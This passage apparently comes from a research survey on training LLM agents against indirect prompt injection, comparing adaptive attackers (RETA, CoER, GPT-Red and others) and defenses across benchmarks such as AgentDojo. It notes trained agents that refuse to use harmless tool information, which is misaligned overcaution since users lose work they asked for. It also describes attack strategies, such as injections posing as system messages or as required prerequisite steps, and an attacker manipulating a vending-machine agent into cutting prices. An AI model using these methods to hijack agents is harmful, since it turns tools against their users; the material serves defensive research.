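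Hashmi and colleagues already replay saved runs this way to reward their attacker, though in a simulated web page, which may not respond the same way twice. Replaying runs to reward the agent's own actions would take a lot of compute. With four candidates at each of the five actions from a4 to a8, and six continuations per candidate, a single attacked hotel run would require 120 partial runs.

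## Training data from attackers that adapt

Most of the training sets described so far use injections that someone wrote or selected before training began. A model can do well on a fixed set by learning what its injections look like, for example that they start with certain phrases or come last in a tool result. A real attacker who sees one wording fail can try another. Several groups therefore train a second model to write the injections and reward it when they work.

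### When the attacker goes second

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and injections. Each attack repeatedly proposed texts, scored how the defended model responded, and revised the most promising ones. The proposals came from gradients, a language model trained by reinforcement learning (RL), a genetic search guided by a language model, or the more than 500 people who entered a competition. Most of the defenses had attack success rates (ASR) near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

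Two of the 12 defenses, Meta-SecAlign and StruQ, were single-turn training methods. Meta-SecAlign's ASR on AgentDojo rose from 2% with the benchmark's fixed attack to 96% with the search, and the RL attacker succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. Many of the successful texts imitated system-level messages. Others, used against a different defense, presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. In the hotel run, such a text would look much like the genuine notice about the mailed code.

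In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues also bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with an attack success rate above 50% against each.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. They compare their results with earlier work on image classifiers, where training on precomputed attacks also failed. Image classifiers gained real protection only when training searched for new attacks as the model learned, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

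He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on smaller models. For each of several defenses on Qwen3-4B, they took the highest attack success rate from a set of static attacks and the highest from six adaptive ones. Averaged over the defenses, the highest rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher than the static one. However, they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because a simple static attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. Some of the difference may therefore come from easier cases.

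### An attacker rewarded for variety

One remedy is to add a trained attacker's output to the training data, but an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works first. He et al. added injections from RL-Hammer, the trained attacker also used to test SRFT, to a set of fixed ones, and the new injections mostly followed two templates. Training on them lowered the average ASR over five unfamiliar families of fixed attack from 33.3% to 19.6%, but raised it on one family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

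Their own method, RETA, also rewards the attacker for variety. The attacker trains against a frozen, undefended copy of the agent. It starts by imitating six families of weak attacks, then writes new injections. A program inserts these into tool results, and the agent then finishes its run. The attacker earns one reward if the agent carries out the injected task and another if the injection uses an unfamiliar strategy.

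Comparing the wording of two injections would count a paraphrase as something new. RETA instead has a language model describe the strategy behind each injection, and turns the description into a vector x. It also keeps a dictionary of 32 basic strategies, whose vectors form the columns of a matrix V. To see which of them best account for the new injection, it looks for weights z that minimize

½‖x − Vz‖² + λ Σ|zj|

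The first term is small when the weighted strategies add up to something close to x. The second pushes most weights to zero, so that only a few strategies take part. A judge model then reads the descriptions of the five strategies with the largest weights and rates, from 1 to 5, how fully they explain the injection. The reward for variety is

r = 1 − (rating − 1) / 4

An injection that the dictionary explains completely is rated 5 and earns the attacker no reward, while one rated 2 earns 0.75. Every 50 training steps, RETA rebuilds the dictionary to include successful attacks rated 1 or 2, so the attacker soon stops getting rewarded for reusing a strategy. The agent later trains on all the successful attacks, whatever their rating.

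There is little evidence that the variety reward itself helps. He et al. trained a new agent on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it on one unfamiliar attack family. Over five phases, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend is better with the reward, but the final agents differ by only five points, and the one trained with the reward only matches the first agent trained without it.

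### Checking actions against the user's task

An attacker can keep rewording an injection but can't change what the user asked for, so RETA trains the agent to justify each tool call by the user's task. To teach this format, He and colleagues collected runs on AgentDyn in which the agent had completed both the user's task and the attacker's. They had the same model rewrite these runs to leave out the attacker's task and add reasoning before each call.

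The agent then trains by RL on the collected attacks, with separate rewards for not carrying out the injected task, for completing the user's task, and for its reasoning. A judge checks at every step whether the agent's reasoning points out any text that tries to redirect the agent, and whether the next call follows from the user's task alone. The GDPO algorithm combines the rewards, as in CoDeL.

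To test whether reasoning helps, He and colleagues first used a simpler setting, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Qwen3-4B on safe versions of attacked runs. The last column gives results for one adaptive attack, a genetic search.

| Training | Benign utility | Static ASR | Utility under static attack | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 33.3% | 44.5% | 57.5% |
| SFT | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.8% | 40.0% |
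| SFT with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.19% | 51.2% | 27.5% |

Reasoning improved every measure. The drop in static ASR is large and based on many runs, but the drop in adaptive ASR, from 40.0% to 27.5%, is a difference of five cases out of 40. SRFT's reasoning helped against a trained attacker only when it compared possible actions. RETA's second check, which ties the reasoning to the next tool call, may serve a similar purpose.

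The table below gives the full method's results on AgentDojo. The adaptive columns average over six attacks, and the static columns average over five attack families that RETA's training left out.

| Model and training | Adaptive ASR | Utility under adaptive attack | Static ASR | Utility under static attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 32.1% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
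| + Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 3.52% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| + RETA | 2.92% | 55.8% | 2.90% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 14.2% | 47.1% | 13.5% | 33.0% | 48.5% |
| + Meta-SecAlign | 5.00% | 47.9% | 2.67% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| + RETA | 3.75% | 49.2% | 1.76% | 36.3% | 45.4% |

RETA has the lowest ASR throughout. Each adaptive figure covers 240 runs, from 40 cases with six attacks each. On Qwen, the attackers succeeded 7 times against RETA and 30 times against Meta-SecAlign. On Llama, they succeeded 9 and 12 times, a difference too small to rank the two methods.

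RETA prevented more hijacks than Meta-SecAlign, but it didn't complete more user tasks without being hijacked. On Qwen, RETA completed 55.8% of tasks under adaptive attack, so it completed at most that share safely. Meta-SecAlign completed 69.2%. Even if every successful attack on it occurred in a run where it also finished the user's task, it would still have completed 56.7% safely.

The six adaptive attacks also weren't all strong. Their average ASR on the undefended Qwen was 32.1%, slightly lower than that of the fixed attacks, even though the adaptive attacks ran on cases chosen for their vulnerability. The genetic search was the most effective against RETA, with an ASR of 7.5%. Meta-SecAlign's ASR averaged 12.5% here but was 96% in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a different model, but the gap still suggests that an "adaptive ASR" means little without a description of the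 attacker.

He and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. With RL on fixed attacks alone, ASR was 26.0% under static attacks and 50.0% under the genetic search. Using the trained attacker's injections lowered these to 4.19% and 17.5%, and the full method lowered them to 2.90% and 7.5%. This suggests that the attacks in the training data matter at least as much as the reasoning. However, the 4.19% and the same version's utility under attack are identical to the figures for SFT with reasoning in the earlier experiment, so one of the two tables may contain a copying error.

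In the remaining failures, the agent either carries out an instruction that its own reasoning correctly called untrusted, or refuses to use harmless information from a tool result, even when the user's task depends on it. The judge's second check may encourage such refusals, because a strict judge could object to fetching the hotel's code, as CoDeL's progress judge might. AgentDyn could have exposed this problem, but He et al. used it for training, not testing.

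RETA's attacker also develops its attacks only against the undefended copy of the agent, never against the agent that RETA trains. In CoDeL, the attack success rate was more than twice as high for an agent trained on a fixed set of attacks as for one whose attacker kept searching for new ones.

### Training both sides together

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) introduced ARLAS, which trains an attacker and an agent against each other because hand-written attack patterns lack variety. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker plants injections between the actions of a web-browsing agent, and the agent also trains against earlier versions of the attacker. Hashmi and colleagues later applied a similar idea to simulated web pages. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extended joint training to a wider range of tasks and attack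 types.

CoER, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the attacker several chances within one run. For example, the agent might ignore the request planted in quote B and book hotel A. If the next tool result also contains a place where the attacker can write, the attacker sees what the agent did instead and tries something else. It can write in each place only once. It sees the agent's messages and tool calls, excerpts from the tool results and its own earlier attempts, but not the agent's private reasoning. It also receives a specification of the tool call or output it is supposed to cause.

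Zhang and colleagues model this as a game in which the two sides' rewards don't sum to a constant. The attacker earns 1 if the agent carries out the injected task, and 0.05 if the attack fails but all its injections had the right format. The agent's reward depends partly on finishing the user's task, but the attacker earns nothing extra for preventing that. This avoids a problem in Hashmi and colleagues' setup, where an attacker could earn credit by making the task impossible.

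Attackers are more effective when they can see the run and their own history. With up to three injections per run, a frozen attacker succeeded against the untrained agent 38.8% of the time when it could see both, and 29.6% when it could see neither. Allowing more injections also makes attacks more effective. In a separate test, the attack success rate was 28.6% with one injection per run, 39.3% with up to three, and 42.1% with no limit.

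Longer tasks were also more vulnerable. The untrained agent's ASR was 24.9% on tasks that took it at most three tool calls when there was no attack, and 55.6% on those that took at least eight. Guo and colleagues had found shorter tasks easier to attack, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a longer run in CoER can give the attacker more places to write.

The attacker and the agent both start from Qwen3.5-9B. An untrained attacker succeeds too rarely to learn much from a reward given only at the end of a run, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune it on 3,995 successful attack conversations generated by two larger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0. The attacker and the agent then train together by RL on 9,529 task setups that contain an attack, and the agent also trains on 3,176 without one. Programs, rather than a language model, check whether the agent's task and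 the attacker's task were completed.

### Pools of past opponents

If each side faces only the latest version of the other, the agent may forget how to resist older attacks, and the attacker may learn tricks that work on just one agent. CoER therefore keeps up to four past versions of each side and mixes them into the attacked runs.

| Attacker | Agent | Share of attacked runs | Side that learns |
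|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 40% | Both |
| Past | Current | 25% | Agent |
| Current | Past | 25% | Attacker |
| Fixed text | Current | 10% | Agent |

The training program saves a new version of each model every 10 updates and considers changing the pool every 20. It favors versions that did well on average over the seven subject areas. A version's weight in the draw is

w = (its average reward) − (lowest average among the candidates) + 0.01

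Three candidates averaging 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 get weights of 0.31, 0.21 and 0.01, so their chances of being drawn first are about 58%, 40% and 2%.

The next table shows the effect of each addition. Zhang and colleagues trained each version once and averaged its results over three rounds of testing. They tested all five versions against the same frozen attacker from the joint training.

| Version | Benign utility | Adaptive ASR | Safe task completion |
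|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| RL on fixed attacks | 75.6% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint training, no past opponents | 80.0% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint training with pools | 79.2% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| + SFT on teachers' runs | 80.5% | 0.22% | 76.2% |

Joint training improved safe task completion noticeably over training on fixed attacks, but the pools added only about two points to either measure. With one training run per version, a gap that small could be due to chance. The pools made a larger difference to the attacker, whose success rate against the untrained agent was 57.4% without them and 65.7% with them, counting only eligible runs that reached an injection.

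### Learning from teachers under attack

After this RL, adaptive attacks still succeeded in 25.78% of runs. The last step reduced that rate to 0.22%, or 8 successes in 3,561 runs.

Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, act as teachers and carry out the training tasks while the trained attackers adapted their attacks to what the teachers did. They kept a run only if the teacher completed the user's task, resisted the attack and finished normally. They also discarded runs with tool errors, more than two repeated calls or more than 15 turns. Keeping one run per task setup left 4,907 attacked runs. They added 853 successful runs in which the teacher never reached an injection, for a total of 5,760. They then trained the agent on every message and tool call the teachers wrote in these runs, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

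RL can only reinforce actions that the agent already sometimes takes, whereas a teacher's run gives it a good action at every step, including those right after an injection. The teachers that the agent learned to copy were also already hard to hijack. Only 0.42% of the same adaptive attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, which supplied 4,662 of the 5,760 runs, and the filter removed any failures.

Safe task completion rose by 21.4 points, mostly on tasks that the agent could already do. About 14 points came from fewer runs in which the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, and about 7 came from more completed tasks.

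The teachers always began a task from its starting state, never from a point where the student had gone wrong, and the filter excluded failed tool calls. Like edited recordings, the data therefore contains few examples of recovering from a mistake.

### Separating the starting model from the demonstrations

The final agent had two advantages over one trained by ordinary SFT. It started from a jointly trained model, and its teachers had faced trained attackers. To separate the effects of these advantages, Zhang and colleagues trained agents with both, each one alone, and neither. Each agent used 5,760 demonstrations from the same teachers on the same tasks, with the same filters and number of updates. The last column gives the share of cases in which at least one of eight attacks succeeded.

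| Starting model | Attacks on the teachers | Adaptive ASR | Safe task completion | ASR over eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed | 15.00% | 58.97% | 23.00% |
| Untrained | Trained attackers | 5.98% | 66.98% | 11.96% |
| Jointly trained | Fixed | 9.01% | 65.04% | 15.00% |
| Jointly trained | Trained attackers | 0.25% | 75.40% | 4.97% |

Having the teachers face trained attackers lowers ASR by about nine points with either starting model. Starting from the jointly trained model lowers it by about six points with either set of demonstrations. The two effects are additive and together bring ASR close to zero.

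The top row is perhaps the most informative, because it shows that imitating teachers that faced fixed attacks cut ASR from about 41% to 15% without any joint training. That is further than all the joint RL cut it on its own. A developer with access to a robust teacher could therefore get much of the benefit from SFT alone. The experiment doesn't include a version trained on the teachers' clean runs, which would show how much of this drop is due to the injections. In ToolHazard's experiments, clean training accounted for nearly all of the larger model's improvement on the paper's own benchmark.

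### An attacker from outside

CoER's main test resembles its training. The test attacker came from the same joint training as the attackers that the teachers faced, has the same base model as the agent, and works in the same seven kinds of environment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers from other model families might find weaknesses that this one misses.

A test on AgentLAB, another benchmark, provides a useful check. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks and could revise each one once if its first attempt at the task failed.

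| Version | ASR, CoER's attacker | ASR, GPT-5.4 | Safe task completion, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Joint training with pools | 25.8% | 15.8% | 70.4% |
| + SFT on teachers' runs | 0.22% | 14.1% | 77.1% |

Against GPT-5.4, joint training produced nearly all of the reduction in ASR. The final step lowered ASR by less than two points, from 150 successful attacks in 949 to 134, though it also raised safe task completion by almost seven points. Against CoER's own attacker, the final step produced most of the reduction in ASR. The 0.22% therefore measures resistance to attackers much like those used to build the demonstrations, and 14% is probably a better guide to how the agent would perform against unfamiliar attackers. Even 14% may be optimistic, since AgentLAB shares some environments with CoER's training.

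Zhang and colleagues tested only one of the four combinations in the four-way experiment against GPT-5.4, so the nine-point benefit of trained attackers might not carry over to a different kind of attacker.

In a further test, they froze the finished agent and continued to train an attacker against it, but the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This rules out the explanation that the agent had learned to resist only one outdated attacker. However, the new attacker started from a version produced by the same joint training, and an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Dhouib and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to train an attacker against RAISED.

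Repeated attempts helped attackers more. The share of cases with at least one success rose from 0.25% to 4.97% over eight attacks by four past attackers, so an attacker who can send eight emails has much better odds than one who sends a single email.

On clean tasks, the final agent completed seven fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than the untrained model, but seven more of AgentDyn's 60. These changes cancel out when the results from both benchmarks are pooled.

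Training against strong attacks has also helped with other loss functions. *SecPO* (2026) combines it with a new form of preference training and has a maximum ASR of 13.3% across three adaptive attacks, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

### Cost and the need for a teacher

Joint training takes a lot of compute because every update requires complete agent runs involving two models. CoER used 56 GPUs for this stage, 40 of them just to generate runs, for an agent with only 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues do not report the total training time or how much compute the teachers' runs took. RETA used eight GPUs and stopped each stage after 250 steps to limit compute. It also makes the agent slower to use because the agent writes out its reasoning before each call.

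CoER would be simpler without the agent's joint training and would still give an ASR of about 6% on its own test. But that joint training also produces the attackers that make the demonstrations useful, so only a developer who can reuse someone else's attackers could skip it.

Dependence on a teacher matters most for frontier developers, because a company training its most capable model may have no better model to copy, while a developer of a small model can copy GLM-5.2. RETA does not need a stronger model to demonstrate the right actions, though it uses a larger one as a judge. RL against an attacker does not need a stronger model to copy either, only a way to check the outcome.

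### Training at AI companies

OpenAI has described the largest effort of this kind. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports training an attacker, also called GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the RL training of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of this attacker to train its production models since GPT-5.2, and used GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6.

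Wallace and colleagues add attacks to ordinary training tasks. They interrupt an agent as it browses the web, reads email, calls a developer's functions or writes code, and let GPT-Red edit one tool result or a few unprotected files. GPT-Red can test drafts on the agent before it submits a final version. It receives a reward if that version works and follows the rules of the exercise, while the agent receives one if it resists the attack and completes its original task. Because the tasks come from the company's normal training, the range of attacks grows as the agent learns to do more things.

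Like He and colleagues, they found that an attacker easily settles on a narrow set of tricks. GPT-Red's predecessors often did this when they trained against one agent. Training against many different agents at once worked better, because an attack that beat one often failed on another. In a smaller experiment on instructions placed directly in the chat, agents that faced a jointly trained attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than agents that faced frozen attackers.

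Nasr and colleagues found people to be better attackers than their automated search. In a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. But GPT-Red later did better than people on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, where it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 more often than the human contestants had. It also manipulated an AI agent running a real vending-machine business in OpenAI's office, getting the agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

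GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of the contestants' original attacks. Both results are limited, because GPT-Red also wrote the attacks that GPT-5.6 had trained on, and the contestants had aimed theirs at older models. Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests, using attacks that had worked before and leaving whole categories out of training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. They call robustness far from solved. Their main results don't include how often GPT-5.6 finished the user's task while under attack, so it is unclear how often it resisted by continuing the task rather than stopping.

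Google DeepMind's training of Gemini 2.5 also used attacks that had succeeded against the model. A common form of adversarial training rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs, which usually come from human testers, prompted models or attacks seen in real use. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of this training. They argue that these collections of inputs are too small, so a model quickly overfits to their patterns.

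## Results on agent injection benchmarks compared

The table below compares scores before and after training for eight training methods. It includes only attacks fixed in advance, because every paper with an adaptive attacker built a different one. The Meta-SecAlign row comes from Peng and colleagues, who tested it alongside SecOPD. Utility under attack counts every completed user task, except in the CoDeL row, where a task counts only if the attack also failed.

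| Method | Base model | Training data | Benchmark | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Qwen3.6-27B | Single-turn pairs | AgentDojo | 26.7% → 5.5% | 92.8% → 92.8% | 74.0% → 90.7% |
| SecOPD | Qwen3.6-27B | Single-turn examples | AgentDojo | 26.7% → 4.7% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 74.0% → 79.8% |
| SRFT | Llama-3.1-8B | Edited recordings with reflections | AgentDojo | 7.6% → 1.3% | 27.8% → 37.1% | 23.1% → 29.1% |
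| SRFT | Qwen3-8B | Edited recordings with reflections | AgentDojo | 17.0% → 1.1% | 60.8% → 51.6% | 50.5% → 46.7% |
| ToolHazard | Qwen3-8B | Generated environments | AgentDojo | 29.2% → 18.3% | – | 43.1% → 52.1% |
| RAISED | Gemma-4-12B | The model's own runs | AgentDojo | 39.5% → 1.0% | 84.5% → 83.5% | 64.0% → 80.5% |
| RAISED | Gemma-4-12B | The model's own runs | AgentDyn | 53.4% → 1.6% | 61.7% → 60.0% | 55.5% → 55.5% |
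| CoDeL | Llama-3.1-8B | AgentDojo runs and searched attacks | AgentDojo, held-out requests | 18.9% → 5.1% | 72.7% → 81.9% | 67.9% → 79.7% |
| RETA | Llama-3.1-8B | AgentDyn runs and a trained attacker | AgentDojo | 13.5% → 1.8% | 48.5% → 45.4% | 33.0% → 36.3% |
| CoER | Qwen3.5-9B | Rewritten AgentDyn tasks and trained attackers | AgentDojo | 13.3% → 2.2% | 7 fewer of 97 tasks | 84.6% → 86.3% |
| CoER | Qwen3.5-9B | Rewritten AgentDyn tasks and trained attackers | AgentDyn | 31.8% → 2.5% | 7 more of 60 tasks | 54.3% → 66.8% |

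Each row compares a model before and after training under the same test conditions, and the attack success rate (ASR) falls in every row. In most rows the trained agent also completes more tasks under attack, so its ASR did not fall just because it stopped working on its tasks.

Comparisons between rows are much less reliable, because baselines can differ between papers even when they use the same model and versions of the same benchmark. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B started at 7.6% in one paper and 18.9% in the other, so SRFT's lower final result (1.3%, against 5.1% for CoDeL) may not mean that SRFT works better.

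### One undefended model, three baselines

He and colleagues, who developed RETA, provide a third measurement of the same untrained model.

| Tested by | ASR | Benign utility | ASR divided by benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (SRFT) | 7.6% | 27.8% | 0.27 |
| He and colleagues (RETA) | 13.5% | 48.5% | 0.28 |
| Yang and colleagues (CoDeL) | 18.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 |

The ratio in the last column is almost constant. One explanation is that Llama is about equally easy to mislead in all three tests, but some test conditions make it easier to complete any task, whether the user's or the attacker's. However, three ratios can agree by chance, and Qwen3-4B doesn't follow the pattern. The untrained model's ASR is 3.4% in Chen and colleagues' tests, 10.9% in Wang and colleagues' and 33.3% in He and colleagues', while its benign utility varies much less, at 43%, 58% and 62%.

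The papers describe their test conditions in enough detail to narrow down the causes of Llama's results. Wang and colleagues ran AgentDojo's own programs, while Yang and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, simulate the tools and judge whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. A real booking function rejects a call with a missing date, but a model simulating the function may accept it. That leniency would make both tasks easier for the agent to complete.

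Yang and colleagues also had the agent write each step as one small structured object containing a thought, a tool name and arguments, with worked examples in the prompt. This may be easier for an 8B model than its usual tool-call format.

The same prompt tells the agent to treat instructions in tool results as untrusted and not to take any action the user didn't request. This warning should lower the ASR, so the higher ASR must come from other differences that outweigh it. The warning also means that the "no defense" row in CoDeL's results already includes a defensive prompt.

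Errors by the judge account for only a small part of the gap. At the error rates from its check against human labels (3 of 40 successes missed, 2 of 40 failures miscounted), the true ASR *p* behind a measured 18.9% would satisfy

0.189 = 0.925p + 0.05(1 − p)

which gives about 16%.

The mix of cases has a larger effect. Of the 949 cases in the current version of AgentDojo, 560 take place in the office workspace, 144 in the bank, 140 in the travel agency and 105 in Slack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks on the untrained Llama succeeded 27.1% of the time in the bank and 23.8% in Slack, but only 4.3% in the travel agency and 0.4% in the workspace. That comes to 72 hijacks, of which 64 were in the bank or Slack. The benchmark's first version has the same number of cases in those two environments and in the travel agency, but only 240 in the workspace. With the same rate in each environment,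 the ASR for the first version would be

(39 + 25 + 6 + 1) / 629 ≈ 11.3%

instead of 7.6%, without any change in the model's behavior. Yang and colleagues used yet another release of AgentDojo, one with a label on every step, and held out part of it for testing. If that part contains more banking and Slack cases, the ASR would be higher for this reason alone.

The wording of the attacks also differs between studies. Wang and colleagues used AgentDojo's default attack, a message written as if from the user that tells the agent it must do the injected task first, whereas He and colleagues averaged their results over five families of attack. ToolHazard's experiments showed that the style of an attack can matter a lot.

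### Why Meta-SecAlign's and SecOPD's utility varies

Several groups have tested Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo and reported benign utility from 24% to 93%. Most of that range comes from differences in base models and test conditions, so the change from each group's own untrained model is more informative.

| Tested by | Base model | Benign utility | Change in points | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
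| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% → 87.6% | −2 | 2.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 92.8% → 92.8% | 0 | 5.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% → 23.7% | −4 | 1.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% → 46.4% | −2 | 2.7% |
| Dhouib and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% → 77.3% | −7 | 1.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2% → 45.6% | −18 | 6.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% → 45.6% | −27 | 2.5% |

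The first five rows agree fairly well, with losses of zero to seven points. Yang and colleagues measured much larger losses, and the difference is even greater for SecOPD. Its developers measured a benign utility of 90.7%, about two points below the untrained model. Yang and colleagues measured 27.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3% on Llama, losses of 36 and 62 points.

They took these low scores as a sign that both methods tend to make models abandon tasks. That may be true of the models they trained, but they had retrained both methods on their own data, using models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. All the methods also shared one system prompt and one format for tool calls. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD train a model to treat text as untrusted when it appears in a separate message role reserved for outside data. If the shared format doesn't use that role, the model lacks the cue it was trained to use.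 Peng and colleagues kept the role in their agent tests, used a much larger model and had it generate reasoning before acting.

In CoDeL's own results, Meta-SecAlign safely completed about 60% of the attacked tasks on both models but only 45.6% of the clean ones. This is odd, because an injection should make a task harder. The clean and attacked scores probably come from different mixes of tasks. If so, the gap between them is a poor measure of how much an attack reduces the agent's usefulness to the user.

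The amount of training data also matters. Dhouib and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign on only about 5,000 examples, compared with 19,157 in the original work. Anyone who retrains a competing method has to make such choices, and an unlucky choice can make the method look much worse than it is.

The test conditions in the first two rows were unusually favorable because both groups repeated the user's request after every tool result. Dhouib and colleagues found that this reminder alone lowered the untrained Nemotron's ASR from 11.7% to 6.3% on AgentDojo and from 26.7% to 7.0% on InjecAgent, while Gemma's fell only from 39.5% to 34.1% on AgentDojo. The reminder also lowered Gemma's score on BFCL, a test of ordinary function calling, from 57% to 33%.

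Even a comparison within one paper can be slightly uneven. Peng and colleagues allowed SecOPD up to 32,768 tokens of context but limited the untrained model and Meta-SecAlign to 16,384. A longer context can only help an agent finish its tasks, so this difference doesn't explain why SecOPD completed fewer tasks under attack than Meta-SecAlign.

### What an average over environments can hide

SRFT raised Llama's utility under attack from 23.1% to 29.1% overall, but lowered it in AgentDojo's travel agency.

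| Llama-3.1-8B in the travel agency | Untrained | Meta-SecAlign | SRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 10.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| Utility under attack | 12.9% | 17.9% | 7.1% |
| ASR | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |

After SRFT, the agent completed 5 of the 20 clean travel tasks but only 10 of the 140 attacked ones. No attack succeeded, so the injections disrupted the agent's work without taking control of it. Training on the correct continuation should prevent this failure, which neither the ASR nor the overall average reveals. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with CoER, whose last training stage lowered safe task completion in the travel agency by 15 points under AgentDojo's default attack, while the ASR there stayed at 2.9%.

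Wang and colleagues combine security and utility in a single score,

utility under attack + (100 − ASR)

By this measure, SRFT scores 127.8 on Llama, Meta-SecAlign 118.1 and the untrained model 115.5. But an agent that does nothing scores 100, so most of each total is credit for not being hijacked. Safe task completion is a better single metric because an idle agent scores zero on it.

Small differences between methods may also be due to chance. If the cases were independent, the standard error of a measured rate *p* over *n* cases would be

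√( p(1 − p) / n )

An ASR of 1% over 949 cases has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the 0.95% for Meta-SecAlign and the 1.26% for SRFT on the same Llama model are practically the same. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 949 cases reuse the same 97 user tasks. Benign utility is less precise, with a standard error of about 3.6 points for a score of 85% on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 6.3 points for 60% on AgentDyn's 60. Comparing two agents on identical tasks is somewhat more precise, but a gap of two or three points in utility is still weak evidence that one agent is better.

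Results also vary between training runs. Over three runs, RAISED's ASR for Gemma on AgentDyn averaged 1.6% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. For most of the other methods, the first table's results come from a single trained model, so they can't show whether those methods vary similarly.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo can disagree about a model

The next table gives the ASR of three untrained models. The second InjecAgent column is for the version with the reinforcing phrase.

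| Untrained model | InjecAgent | InjecAgent, reinforced | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.0% | 0.4% | 39.5% | 53.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 26.7% | 33.7% | 11.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.5% | 22.7% | 13.3% | 31.8% |

Gemma is the safest of the three models on InjecAgent but the most vulnerable on the other two benchmarks. InjecAgent's instructions are usually blunt, so Gemma may simply have learned to recognize that kind of text. A defense tested only on InjecAgent with a model like Gemma would have almost nothing to improve.

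The reinforcing phrase can make an attack easier to catch. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that removes tool results it flags as suspicious, lowered Nemotron's ASR only from 26.7% to 24.7% on the basic version, but from 33.7% to 0.2% on the reinforced version. The injected tasks were the same, so the classifier must have been reacting mainly to the phrase.

The scenarios are not too easy for models to resist. The attacker that Wang and colleagues trained against the undefended Llama succeeded in nearly all of its InjecAgent test cases, though these covered only direct harm, not data theft. A near-zero score on InjecAgent therefore shows that a model resists a particular set of fixed texts.

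### When training and test environments overlap

AgentDojo's fixed attacks are also weak. In their paper on firewalls for agents, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that simple filters on tool calls and tool results could cut the attack success rate to near zero on several public benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. They attributed this partly to the benchmarks themselves, which they criticized for weak attacks, flawed measures of success and programming errors. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, which supports the criticism that the benchmarks' attacks are weak.

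Another problem is that some researchers now train on the benchmarks. SRFT, ToolHazard, RAISED, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD did not train in AgentDojo's environments, so their scores there show how well the training carries over to unfamiliar tools. CoDeL trained in those environments, and although Yang and colleagues split the data by user request so that the test requests are new, the tools, the kinds of record and probably many of the injected tasks appear in both the training and test sets. The nine-point rise in Llama's benign utility could come partly from practice with AgentDojo's bank and inbox. Their tests on unfamiliar attacks don't rule this out, because they use AutoDojo, ASPI and LatentDojo, which are all built on AgentDojo.

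For CoER, Zhang and colleagues rewrote AgentDyn tasks and varied the starting data and injection locations across the three AgentDyn and four AgentDojo environments. They excluded AgentDyn's official test cases but trained and tested the agent in the same seven environments. They say that neither of their tests with fixed attacks shows that the agent resists templates it hadn't seen.

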